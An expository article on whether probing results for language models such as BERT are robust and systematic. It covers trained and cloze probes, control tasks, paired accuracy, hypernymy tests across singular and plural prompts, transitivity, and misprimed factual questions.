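# Robustness and Systematicity of Probing Results in Language Models

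## What does a probe measure, and when is its result robust or systematic?

Probing methods test what a language model has learned. A researcher either trains a small classifier to read some property off the model's internal activations, or gives the model a sentence with a gap and looks at how it fills the gap. Each method yields a score, usually from one kind of input, which can make the score misleading. *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) reports an example from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and trained largely on filling in hidden words. Offered nine categories (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower, vegetable), BERT completes "A car is a ___" with "vehicle". Offered the same nine in the plural, it completes "cars are ___" with "trees". Anyone who knows that a car is a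 vehicle also knows that cars are vehicles, so the plural answer casts doubt on whether the singular one reflected that knowledge.

### Trained probes

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and each layer rewrites that list using the surrounding text. The list at a given layer is the token's representation, a vector h with d entries; in the smaller version of BERT, d is 768. A researcher has to choose which layer and which token to read, and the choice affects the results. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent true and false statements, and they read the vector at the full stop. When they read it at the last word instead, the vectors sometimes grouped mainly by that word, so statements ending in "China" lay together whether they were true or false.

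A trained probe is a classifier that a researcher fits to such vectors while the model itself stays frozen. The usual form is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the estimated probability that the input has the property, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b shifts the threshold. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples and score the probe by its accuracy on examples it has not seen. The probe predicts that the property is present when w·h + b is above zero, so w defines a direction in the space of representations. High accuracy means that a linear function can recover the property from the vector. Low accuracy can mean either that the property is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out. Some researchers therefore use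 a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can pick up non-linear patterns. MLP probes have their own problems, which control tasks expose.

The mass-mean probe is simpler still. It takes the average vector of the positive examples, μ⁺, and subtracts the average vector of the negative ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and p = sigmoid(θ·h)

Marks and Tegmark proposed using the difference between class means because logistic regression can miss the direction a researcher is looking for. Suppose vectors have two entries, truth moves a vector by +1 or −1 along (1, 0), and an irrelevant feature moves it by anything from −3 to +3 along (1, 1). True statements then lie on one slanted line and false statements on a parallel one. Logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which runs between the two lines. Its direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the truth direction.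 The class means differ by (2, 0), which points along the truth direction.

However, the irrelevant feature still shifts scores along (1, 0), so the probe misclassifies some statements. For test data from the same distribution as the training data, Marks and Tegmark correct for this with the inverse covariance matrix, p = sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹h). In their experiments, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression. The example also assumes that the irrelevant feature occurs equally often among true and false statements. If it occurs more often among the true ones, it contributes to the difference in means, and the probe's direction partly represents the irrelevant feature. Logistic regression has the same weakness, since it will use any feature that helps separate the classes.

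### Cloze probes

A cloze probe needs no training. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary at the gap, and the researcher checks where the expected word ranks. Under open-vocabulary scoring, the answer counts as correct if the expected word ranks in the top k of the whole vocabulary, where k is usually 1 or 5. Under closed-set scoring, the researcher compares only the words on a fixed list of candidates.

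Open-vocabulary and closed-set scoring can disagree about the same output. For "A car is a ___", BERT ranks "car" first over its full vocabulary and "vehicle" second. Open-vocabulary scoring with k = 1 counts this as an error, but closed-set scoring counts it as correct because "vehicle" ranks highest among the nine categories. Neither method is clearly better. Open-vocabulary scoring rejects true answers that the researcher did not list, such as "animal" for a robin. With closed-set scoring, random guessing among nine categories is right 11 percent of the time, and the results omit any words that the model ranked above all nine.

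The probabilities support finer measures than right and wrong. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | context)

A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. The perplexity of a text is 2 raised to its average surprisal per token, so a text that averages 3 bits has a perplexity of 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. In models that process text from left to right, the context is everything before the word, while BERT's context also includes what comes after it.

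A sentence can have low surprisal for many reasons. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge among the influences on a sentence's probability. A researcher therefore cannot draw conclusions about grammar from a single surprisal value.

### Linked inputs and paired accuracy

The standard remedy is the minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the feature being tested. "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" have the same topic and length, and nearly all the same words. If a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, topic and length cannot be the reason.

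A minimal pair is one result of perturbing an input, which means making a small change whose effect on the correct answer is known in advance. Often the correct answer stays the same, as when someone rewords a question or adds an irrelevant clause, but sometimes it should flip. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) gives the example of a question asking which of two plant genera, Marsilea or Brabejum, has more species, and a copy that asks which has "less". A model that has only learned to associate "Marsilea" with "more" can answer the original correctly but should fail on the copy.

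Scoring the two questions separately would credit such a model with 50 percent. Paired accuracy gives credit only for whole sets:

paired accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

where cᵢ is 1 if the model answers every version of item i correctly, and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) sets the same all-or-nothing requirement for groups of any size and calls it contrast consistency.

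Paired accuracy depends partly on ordinary accuracy, so the two should be read together. For sets of two, an average accuracy of a allows any paired accuracy from 2a − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to a. If a model is right 75 percent of the time and its errors come in whole pairs, it gets both versions right for three quarters of the items and both wrong for the rest, so its paired accuracy is 75 percent. If every error instead falls in a different pair, paired accuracy drops to 50 percent, and the model gets half of all items right in one version and wrong in the other. Only the first pattern looks like knowledge that the model either has or lacks.

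### Robustness and systematicity

A probing result is robust to a particular change if it stays the same under that change and the change is irrelevant to the tested property. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built difference-of-means directions from prompts that announced an evaluation and prompts that read as ordinary use. Two directions built with the same wording on separate halves of the items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Two directions built with different wordings around the same task text had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The result was robust to a change of items but not to a change of phrasing, so the more common check, testing on a fresh sample of items, would not have revealed the problem. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a similar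 weakness in a study where OLMo models processed short lists of sentences. Probes that were fitted once and then kept fixed were sensitive to changes in the text and in the numbering.

Systematicity concerns whether a competence that appears in one case extends to all the cases that depend on the same knowledge, even when something relevant changes between them. The idea comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They contrasted this with learning a language from a huge phrase book, where one could memorise any entry and remain ignorant of all the others. Their explanation was that speakers build sentences out of parts. They argued that thoughts must have parts too, and that the mind therefore could not be a connectionist network, the kind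 of system from which today's language models descend. Probing research can use their test without accepting that conclusion.

They added a qualification that matters for probing, which is that systematicity belongs to the mastery of syntax and not to vocabulary. A person can know what "cat" means without knowing what "deciduous conifer" means. By that standard, a model that classes a robin as a bird but cannot say what an awl is merely lacks knowledge of awls. It is harder to explain why a model would class "a robin" correctly and "robins" incorrectly, because both questions depend on the same fact and differ only in grammar. Linked queries like these form a consistency check, which a model with the relevant knowledge should pass as a whole.

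Robustness and systematicity can each occur without the other. A model might correctly identify who loves whom in every rewording of "John loves the girl" but fail on every wording of "The girl loves John", which would make it robust but not systematic. Another model might be systematic but not robust, handling both sentences in one prompt format and neither in a different one.

### Control tasks and selectivity

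Researchers had worried about what probes measure before they began testing for consistency, and their best-known safeguard addresses a different problem. With enough training data, a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn almost any task from vectors that preserve the input, whether or not the model has done any of the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that same tag. Nothing about English helps with such a task, so a probe can only succeed by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

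selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, reached 97.2 percent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was only a tenth of a point more accurate on real tags, but it had a far greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to fewer than fifty raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on real tags.

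Selectivity can also change the ranking of representations, as the part-of-speech results of Hewitt and Liang show:

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP probe: accuracy | MLP probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |

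The second layer has almost the same accuracy as a network that has learned nothing from context, but the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the other two representations rely more on word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task for not resembling language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solver only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on a random-tag task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite. The measure's suspect assumption is that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task, when in fact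 it contains the word's identity, which determines the answer in this task.

Even a control task that worked perfectly would not show what the probe has found. Suppose that in a set of statements, all the true ones are short and all the false ones are long. A probe that reads length scores 100 percent. When the labels are shuffled, length no longer predicts them, so the probe's score falls to about 50 percent. The probe therefore has high selectivity even though it has learned nothing about truth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* thus claims too much when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of word meaning across model layers, still uses selectivity as its primary outcome, partly to guard against correlations with unrelated properties of words. But shuffling the labels destroys those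 correlations along with the one of interest, so selectivity cannot show which of them the probe was using.

According to Ravichander and colleagues, control tasks test attribution and consistency tasks test validity. A control task tests whether the score comes from the representation or from a probe that memorised its labels, while a consistency task tests whether researchers have interpreted the finding correctly.

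Recent work increasingly combines the two. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) aims to detect with probes whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Braun notes that a probe will use any difference between two sets of texts, including topic and style when one set is older than the other. Braun therefore requires both a random-label control and the strongest possible classifier built from surface differences alone. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) controls for surface cues more directly. Its test for moral content keeps the morally loaded verb the same within each pair, so that only the context can distinguish the two halves. The probe still reached 0.85 on sentence constructions absent from its training data. That is much better evidence than selectivity alone could give, although the paper leaves transfer to paraphrases for future work.

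### Four things that can fail

A consistency check can fail because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because of a problem with the probe, the wording or the perturbation. Telling these causes apart takes further experiments, such as rephrasing the question in several ways or changing the representation directly.

In the car example, BERT may not represent the fact in any form that carries over from the singular to the plural. The probe could also be responsible, because a closed list forces a choice even when the model gives all nine words low probability. A trained probe could fail comparably if its direction depended on a cue found only in singular sentences. The wording could also be the cause, since people seldom have reason to write "cars are vehicles" and an unusual prompt may not bring out what a model has learned. Finally, the perturbation may have changed more than the researcher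 intended. Going from "A car is a ___" to "cars are ___" makes the noun plural, but it also removes the article before the gap, so "expensive" fits there as well as "vehicles" does.

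## Does a model that completes "a robin is a bird" also complete "robins are birds"?

The car prompts followed up a more favourable result from Ettinger (2019), *What BERT is not*. Ettinger took 18 nouns and nine category words from a 1983 experiment on human brain responses and had BERT complete sentences such as "A robin is a ___". Linguists call "bird" the hypernym of "robin", and the relation hypernymy. The smaller version of BERT ranked the expected category first for 38.9 percent of the nouns and in its top five for all of them. Whenever its first choice was wrong, it had repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative. When Ettinger compared the right category with one wrong category ("bird" against "tree"), BERT always gave the right one the higher probability. Ettinger called BERT "very strong at associating nouns with hypernyms", although it still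 gave "bird" the higher probability after "A robin is not a ___".

Ettinger also warned that the test sets were small. Even if the 18 nouns were a random sample, a perfect score on them would be compatible with a true success rate of about 85 percent.

### Singular, plural and contextual prompts

Ravichander and colleagues kept the nine categories and raised the number of nouns to 576. They took only nouns with a single sense from WordNet, a hand-built database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy from specific to general. They put each noun into a singular prompt ("A robin is a ___") and a plural one ("Robins are ___").

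For 186 of the nouns, they added a Wikipedia sentence with the noun replaced by a blank that BERT should fill with the category, such as "A ___ perches in its nest". Many sentences would not have worked. "The New York Public Library fired John" rules out the answer "building", because buildings do not fire people. A sentence about efforts to save the robin would suit insects as well as birds. "The largest salmon caught in the lake was 150cm" can be true when the same sentence about fish is false.

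Under open-vocabulary scoring, BERT did much worse on the larger set. It ranked the expected category first for 23.09 percent of the nouns and in the top five for only 48.96 percent, down from 100 percent. Ravichander and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 errors. In 14 percent, BERT named a valid category that was not on their list, and in 10 percent it repeated the noun. Another 30 percent were vague answers such as "An imaret is a noun", and 12 percent were fragments of the noun, as in "A penknife is a pen". They suspect that BERT learned this last pattern from true sentences like "A steamboat is a boat".

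Since open-vocabulary scoring penalises some correct answers, the main comparison uses closed-set scoring over the nine categories. It includes three kinds of static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. For these, the answer is whichever category word has the vector closest in direction to the noun's. A further control gives BERT only the noun and a gap ("robin ___"), with nothing to indicate that the prompt concerns categories. The scores are percentages of the 576 nouns:

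| Method | Singular | Plural | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest category | 22.92 | 22.92 | 22.92 |
| FastText vectors | 12.15 | 11.11 | 1.91 |
| GloVe vectors | 58.16 | 50.17 | 35.24 |
| word2vec vectors | 60.59 | 54.69 | 43.75 |
| BERT, noun and gap only | 30.56 | 39.76 | 20.66 |
| BERT, full prompt | 67.53 | 44.10 | 36.63 |

BERT scores highest in the singular, but GloVe and word2vec both beat it in the plural, and word2vec also beats it on paired accuracy. Someone who ran only the singular test would credit BERT with almost twice as many nouns as it gets right in both forms.

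### How closely the two answers go together

Ravichander and colleagues report that BERT was right in both forms for 36.63 percent of the nouns, only in the singular for 30.9 percent, only in the plural for 7.4 percent and in neither for 25 percent. As numbers of nouns, these shares are:

| | Plural right | Plural wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular right | 211 | 178 | 389 |
| Singular wrong | 43 | 144 | 187 |
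| Total | 254 | 322 | 576 |

Suppose that success in one form had no bearing on success in the other. The share of nouns right in both would then be the product of the two accuracies:

0.6753 × 0.4410 = 0.298

The actual figure is about seven percentage points higher, a difference of about 40 nouns. BERT gets the plural right for 54 percent of the nouns it got right in the singular, and for only 23 percent of those it got wrong. The two answers are related, but BERT still gets the plural wrong for nearly half of the nouns it got right in the singular.

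Even this modest link may not come entirely from knowledge. A method that always names the most common category is right in both forms for 22.92 percent of the nouns, compared with about 5 percent if its successes in the two forms were independent. If BERT favours a certain category in both prompts, that preference will make it right in both forms for the members of that category.

Results were similar for the contextual sentences. BERT chose the right category in 73.66 percent of them, while always naming the most common category would be right in 31.72 percent. But of the 186 nouns that had singular, plural and contextual prompts, BERT was right on all three for only 62 (33.33 percent). Always naming the most common category would be right for 59.

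### Why word vectors do well

With word2vec, 72 percent of the singular successes carry over to the plural. This is less surprising in view of what the vectors contain. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the fact that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to appear near each other in text. For two words i and j they measure this with

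M_ij = (P_ij − P_i·P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i·P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding the words near each other and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M_ij is zero if the words meet only as often as chance would have it. On average it falls off roughly exponentially with the number of links d between the words in the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart fit the curve f(d) = 1.967·e^(−1.235d), and they use the fact that word2vec's vectors can be computed from the main eigenvectors of the matrix M.

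A simplified case with four words shows what follows. "Bird" and "fish" are two links apart, through "animal", and so are "flower" and "tree", through "plant". Any animal is four links from any plant. The curve gives f(0) = 1.97, f(2) = 0.17 and f(4) = 0.01. The strength of each contrast in the vectors is an eigenvalue of the four-by-four matrix:

animals against plants: f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4) ≈ 2.11

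bird against fish: f(0) − f(2) ≈ 1.80

The broad split is stronger than the fine one, and Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any regular two-way tree as long as f is positive and decreasing. They find the pattern in word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google language model. They conclude that such a layout need not reflect any mechanism specific to hierarchies.

word2vec can therefore match "robins" with "birds" simply because the words keep similar company. Its score is a useful yardstick for BERT, since it shows how far mere relatedness goes on this test, but it is poor evidence that the vectors represent robins as a kind of bird. FastText, which builds its vectors partly from pieces of words, scores no better than random guessing among nine categories, so the success of static vectors also depends on how they were made.

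A model's arrangement of categories also seems to be a poor indicator of how well it can use its taxonomic knowledge. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) compares language models with counterparts trained on images as well as text. The arrangement was almost the same in both (similarities of 0.95 or more), but the extra training helped the models use the knowledge, as the title states.

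### Is the plural to blame, or the prompt?

The obvious objection to the plural test is that an adjective can also complete "Robins are ___", just as it can complete "cars are ___". Closed-set scoring excludes adjectives, but the nine nouns it ranks are all unlikely completions, so their order may depend more on how common each noun is in general than on anything the model associates with robins.

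The control condition in the table supports this objection. Adding "is a" to the bare singular noun raises BERT's accuracy from 30.56 to 67.53 percent, a gain of 37 points. Adding "are" to the bare plural noun raises it only from 39.76 to 44.10 percent, a gain of just over four points.

An example from Ravichander and colleagues supports the same conclusion. BERT completes "An aircraft is a ___" with "vehicle" but "aircraft are ___" with "fish". The noun is the same in both prompts, so an unfamiliar plural form cannot explain the change. Only the words around the noun and the form of the candidate answers changed.

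The singular prompt also has a flaw, which favours BERT. The prompts for insects end in "an" ("A bedbug is an ___"), and "insect" is the only one of the nine category words that begins with a vowel, so the article alone is enough to identify it. Ettinger had observed that BERT is extremely good at using "a" and "an" to narrow down the next word, so some of its singular successes with insects probably rest on this cue. The plural prompt has no article. Part of the drop from singular to plural may therefore come from losing the cue, in which case the singular score overstates BERT's knowledge of the categories and the lower plural score is weaker evidence that it lacks that knowledge.

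How much the wording matters became clearer when Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT’s Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, tried a range of singular prompts on 863 nouns from 25 categories. They used open-vocabulary scoring, and these are the percentages of nouns for which BERT ranked the expected category first:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A robin is a type of ___. | 16.2 |
| A robin is a ___. | 30.3 |
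| My favorite ___ is a robin. | 35.7 |
| a ___, such as a robin | 48.3 |
| A robin is a ___. So is a sparrow. | 51.7 |

The prompt that states the relation most explicitly does worst. Hanna and Mareček think this is because "is a type of" is rarer in BERT's training text, which suggests that familiar wording matters more than clear wording. The last prompt does best, but it also contains more information, since the researchers picked the second noun from the same category. When an automatic method chose that noun instead, accuracy fell to 41.2 percent.

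Some of the remaining errors came from the scoring. Of 100 answers marked wrong with the "such as" prompt, 35 were correct but not listed in the dataset, like "felony" for embezzlement. If that rate holds for all the errors, the true accuracy is about 66 percent.

However, better prompts can also distort the results. On a second dataset of 1,500 words, BERT's top 15 answers to the "such as" prompt included "few" for 438 words, presumably because "a few, such as" is a common phrase. The "favorite" prompt often produced "word" or "thing". Hanna and Mareček concluded that BERT has some knowledge of hypernymy, but that they could not determine by prompting whether it understood the relation or had memorised the pairs.

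These results weaken the claim that BERT lacks the knowledge that robins are birds. However, the singular score is still not a robust measure of that knowledge, because it ranges from 16 to 52 percent depending on the wording. Neither study includes a fairer plural test, which would use a prompt where a noun is expected, such as "___ such as robins". Hanna and Mareček avoided plurals because BERT splits many plural category words into several tokens, and a single gap can hold only one token.

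### Frequency and memorisation

Ravichander and colleagues looked for signs that BERT was recalling sentences from its training text, which included Wikipedia. The nouns it classified correctly appeared in Wikipedia 5,098 times on average, compared with 4,360 for the others, a small but statistically significant difference. When a noun and its category appeared in Wikipedia in the exact form of the prompt, "[noun] is a [category]", BERT was right 78.34 percent of the time, well above its average. The researchers suggest that BERT may be acting as "a sophisticated n-gram index", a store of word sequences.

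The evidence for memorisation is suggestive at best. Pairs written down as plain definitions may also involve more typical members of their categories, and BERT could do better on those for other reasons. Memorisation of this one template cannot account for much of the singular score unless a large share of the pairs occur in it. About four fifths of all the pairs would have to occur in that exact form for accuracy on the unseen pairs to fall to 22.92 percent, the rate for always naming the most common category. BERT may still have memorised the pairs more loosely, from many phrasings, which is much harder to rule out.

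The asymmetry between the two prompts is consistent with a model relying on definitions. Encyclopaedias define things in the singular, so such a model would do better with "A robin is a ___" than with "Robins are ___".

### From new contexts to new categories

The prompts test whether knowledge of one noun carries over to another context. Whether a pattern learned from some nouns carries over to others is a separate matter, and Ravichander and colleagues tested it with a trained probe. (They call the first kind of generalisation syntagmatic and the second paradigmatic, terms that go back to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure.) The probe receives BERT's representations of a noun and a category word, w₁ and w₂, each taken from a Wikipedia sentence. It combines them into one long vector:

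x = [w₁ ; w₂ ; w₂ − w₁ ; w₁ ⊙ w₂]

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A network with one hidden layer of 300 units then decides whether the second word is a category of the first. Half of the pairs are false, and the false ones are moderately hard, because the wrong category comes from the same broad group (animals, plants or objects) as the right one. "Skyscraper" might appear with "vehicle", for example.

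None of the test nouns appeared in training. The BERT probe reached 92.81 percent accuracy when the category words had appeared in training, but only 58.48 percent when they were also new (chance is 50 percent). Static vectors scored 62.46 and 58.15 percent on the same two tests, so BERT's advantage fell from about 30 points to less than one when the categories were new.

A probe can reach the higher figure without representing any relation between the two words. Suppose it learns a separate rule for each category word c in the training data:

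score(noun, c) = a_c·w₁ + b_c

The direction a_bird points towards the region where the vectors for robins, sparrows and owls lie. The probe was not trained on wrens, but their vector falls in the same region, so the probe accepts "wren, bird" and rejects "wren, insect". It would do equally well if the word "bird" were replaced throughout by "category 1". If the probe is trained without "tool", it has no a_tool and can do no better than chance on "hammer, tool". A real representation of the relation would need one rule that works for any pair, including categories absent from training.

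Ravichander and colleagues checked for a simpler shortcut with a probe that received only the category word. It scored 48.36 percent, so the category words alone did not reveal the labels. This control does not rule out the cluster strategy, which uses both words. But that strategy alone does not explain why static vectors, which also form clusters, reached only 62.46 percent. One possible reason is that the training data contained each pair in several sentences, so the probe received many different BERT vectors for the same noun but the same static vector each time.

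The lower figure is also open to doubt because it may reflect the small number of categories more than it reflects BERT. There were only nine category words, and some were set aside for testing. The paper's appendix gives between 5,892 and 7,936 training examples for each of the three rounds of the test, but it does not list the categories in each round. If the researchers divided them evenly, six were left for training each time. A probe could learn six clusters from thousands of sentences about six categories, but it would have little evidence of what categories in general have in common. The result therefore shows only that this probe found no general relation, and the paper is suitably careful to refer to a function "discoverable by the probing classifier".

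A more recent study removes most of that doubt. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, trained probes on six relations at once, with 3,571 pairs of word senses for hypernymy alone, and made sure that no word occurred in both training and test data. Their probe uses one matrix W_r for each relation r:

z_r = w₁ᵀ W_r w₂

and predicts the relation with the highest score. Since the same matrix applies to every pair, the probe has no separate slot for each category. Its F1 score for hypernymy (an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low) was 0.49 with Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.42 with ModernBERT, a newer model of BERT's type. Subtracting the score of a probe trained on random vectors left 0.25 and 0.23.

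Cao and colleagues also tested the probe's consistency. If a probe labels a pair of words as hypernymy, it should give the reverse relation when the words are swapped. With LLaMA, the probe got both orders right for only 25 percent of the hypernymy pairs, before any correction for chance. The failure on new categories was therefore not limited to BERT or to nine category words, although a non-linear probe might do better.

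The direction of the relation can look much clearer when test words also appear in the training pairs. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information* (2023), Klubička and Kelleher trained a probe to say which word of a pair is more general. It reached an AUC of about 0.92 with ordinary word2vec vectors and about 0.93 with GloVe vectors, where AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The test pairs were new, but their words could have appeared in training pairs. A probe that learns from "north, direction" that "direction" is the general word can reuse this for "south, direction". The two studies report scores on different scales, so the gap between them does not measure how much repeating words helps.

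### Chains of categories

Hypernymy is transitive, so if a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, a robin is an animal. Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, used this as another consistency check on BERT, with 666 chains of three word senses from WordNet. Their probe, which has no weights to fit, joins the vectors of the two words and copies the label of the nearest pair in the training data. It was right on 72.6 percent of all pairs, true and false. When it accepted both links of a chain (A is a B, B is a C), it also accepted the long link (A is a C) 82.4 percent of the time.

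Lin and Ng interpret the missing 17.6 percent as a failure of logical consistency in BERT. But a probe that misses about a third of the true pairs will break some chains whatever BERT represents. The 82.4 percent also partly reflects the design. The probe accepted the long link 66.2 percent of the time on average, and 16 points more often when it had accepted the short links. But the long link shares its first word with one short link and its last word with the other, so a probe that detected only that C is a very general word would tend to accept both "B, C" and "A, C" without any inference.

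To test transitivity more strictly, Cao and colleagues trained the probe only on direct links and tested it on indirect ones. The LLaMA probe stayed at least 0.10 above the random control for words two to six links apart, but fell below it at nine. The ModernBERT probe did somewhat worse, and the static vectors averaged below the control. Words at opposite ends of a long chain, such as the paper's example of "gym" and "object", have little in common, which is a problem if the vectors mostly reflect similarity of context.

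Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, obtained much better results with a different method. They used prompts that state the relation, such as "Tokyo is part of Japan", rather than comparing words from unrelated sentences. They then used a linear map to approximate how the model gets from the vector for "Tokyo" at one layer to the vector for "Japan" at a later one. They fitted the map on some branches of a hierarchy and tested it on others, for example fitting it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing it on Asia and Africa. With Llama 3.1 8B, the map identified the right parent 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a standard linear classifier. When they shuffled the parent labels in the test data, accuracy fell below 2 percent in all four models they studied.

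This test was easier than the one by Cao and colleagues, partly because Sakata and colleagues first discarded the items that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice quiz and used the same prompt template throughout. Their result shows generalisation to new items within one context, but not whether it would extend to other contexts. The two studies are compatible if a model works out a word's category when the prompt requires it but does not encode the relation in the same way wherever the word occurs.

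The linear map results also suggest something between one general relation and a set of separate clusters. A single map for all five subject areas, from places to organisms, still reached 66 percent, compared with 75 percent for separate maps for each area and level of the hierarchy.

The answers were only partly consistent along the chain. In one example, the method correctly placed "dolphin" under cetaceans but then, one level up, placed it under fish. Sakata and colleagues also intervened on the vector for a place to move it to another country, and checked its region and continent. When the new country was in the same region, the region and continent stayed the same 85 percent of the time. When all three should have changed, the country changed as intended in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent. Since the continent changed about twice as often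 as the country, the model was evidently not deriving the continent from the country.

### A store of facts or an agent

How much an inconsistency matters depends on what the researcher wants from the model. Ravichander and colleagues distinguish an instrumentative perspective from an agentive one. The instrumentative perspective treats a language model as a tool for storing and retrieving facts. Someone building a dictionary of categories can pick whichever prompt works best and ignore the plural. BERT does quite well by this standard. With each of three prompts that Hanna and Mareček tried, it outperformed all the unsupervised systems in a public competition on finding hypernyms.

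On the agentive view, a model has competences, and a researcher who reports that it "understands" categories is making a claim about cases beyond the test. Ravichander and colleagues hold that such a claim requires systematicity. They accept that facts can be extracted from BERT but deny that the standard probes reveal a general competence.

The distinction identifies which kind of failure counts, but the agentive view still needs a fair test. People can misread an odd question about something they know, and "Robins are ___" is an odd way to ask for a category. A model's failure there is evidence against a general competence only if the model also fails on plural sentences that clearly ask for a category. The singular score may instead overstate competence, since a model could achieve it with memorised definitions and without having the concept.

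## Do irrelevant words in the context change what a model appears to know?

Researchers can also test a probing result by adding irrelevant words next to the question and leaving the question itself unchanged. To make the test hard, they add attractors, which are words meant to prompt a particular wrong answer.

### Attractors in grammar

The term "attractor" comes from research on how people make verbs agree with their subjects. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", but speakers sometimes say "is" because the singular noun "cabinet" is nearer. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested neural networks on the same problem. They defined an agreement attractor as a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

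Their networks were LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. One was trained on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and was wrong in 0.83 percent of test cases. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the error rate rose to about 6 percent, and with four attractors it reached 17.6 percent.

The overall error rate is low mostly because ordinary sentences are easy. A network that received only the common nouns was wrong in 4.2 percent of cases overall, but in 46.4 percent of cases where the last noun was an attractor.

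Language models, which had no special training on agreement, did worse. A large one from Google made errors in 28.5 percent of sentences with a single attractor. On the hardest sentences, a smaller one that Linzen and colleagues trained was right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so it must have been matching the verb to the attractor.

Later language models did better. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes LSTMs that were trained only to predict the next word and still reached high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Attractors remain a standard way to test syntax, including in work on syntax probes.

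### Wrong answers placed before a factual question

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, carried the idea over to facts. They took cloze questions that the larger version of BERT answered correctly and put a wrong answer in front, followed by a question mark. BERT completes "Birds can ___" with "fly", but it completes "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". They called the added word a misprime and chose it in four ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that BERT lost in two of their datasets, with examples for "Munich is located in ___":

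| Misprime | Example | 386 birthplaces | 7,034 facts from Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 11.7 | 22.1 |
| Answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| One of BERT's own next-best answers | Prussia? | 99.5 | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 98.4 | 41.2 |

The near-total loss on birthplaces probably reflects BERT's weak preference for its original answers as much as the effect of the misprimes. For Anatoly Alexine's birthplace, BERT's first choice was Moscow, with Kiev close behind. After "Kiev?", it chose Kiev with near certainty. A stronger preference could survive a misprime. For example, BERT still called the Quran a "religious" text after "Secular?".

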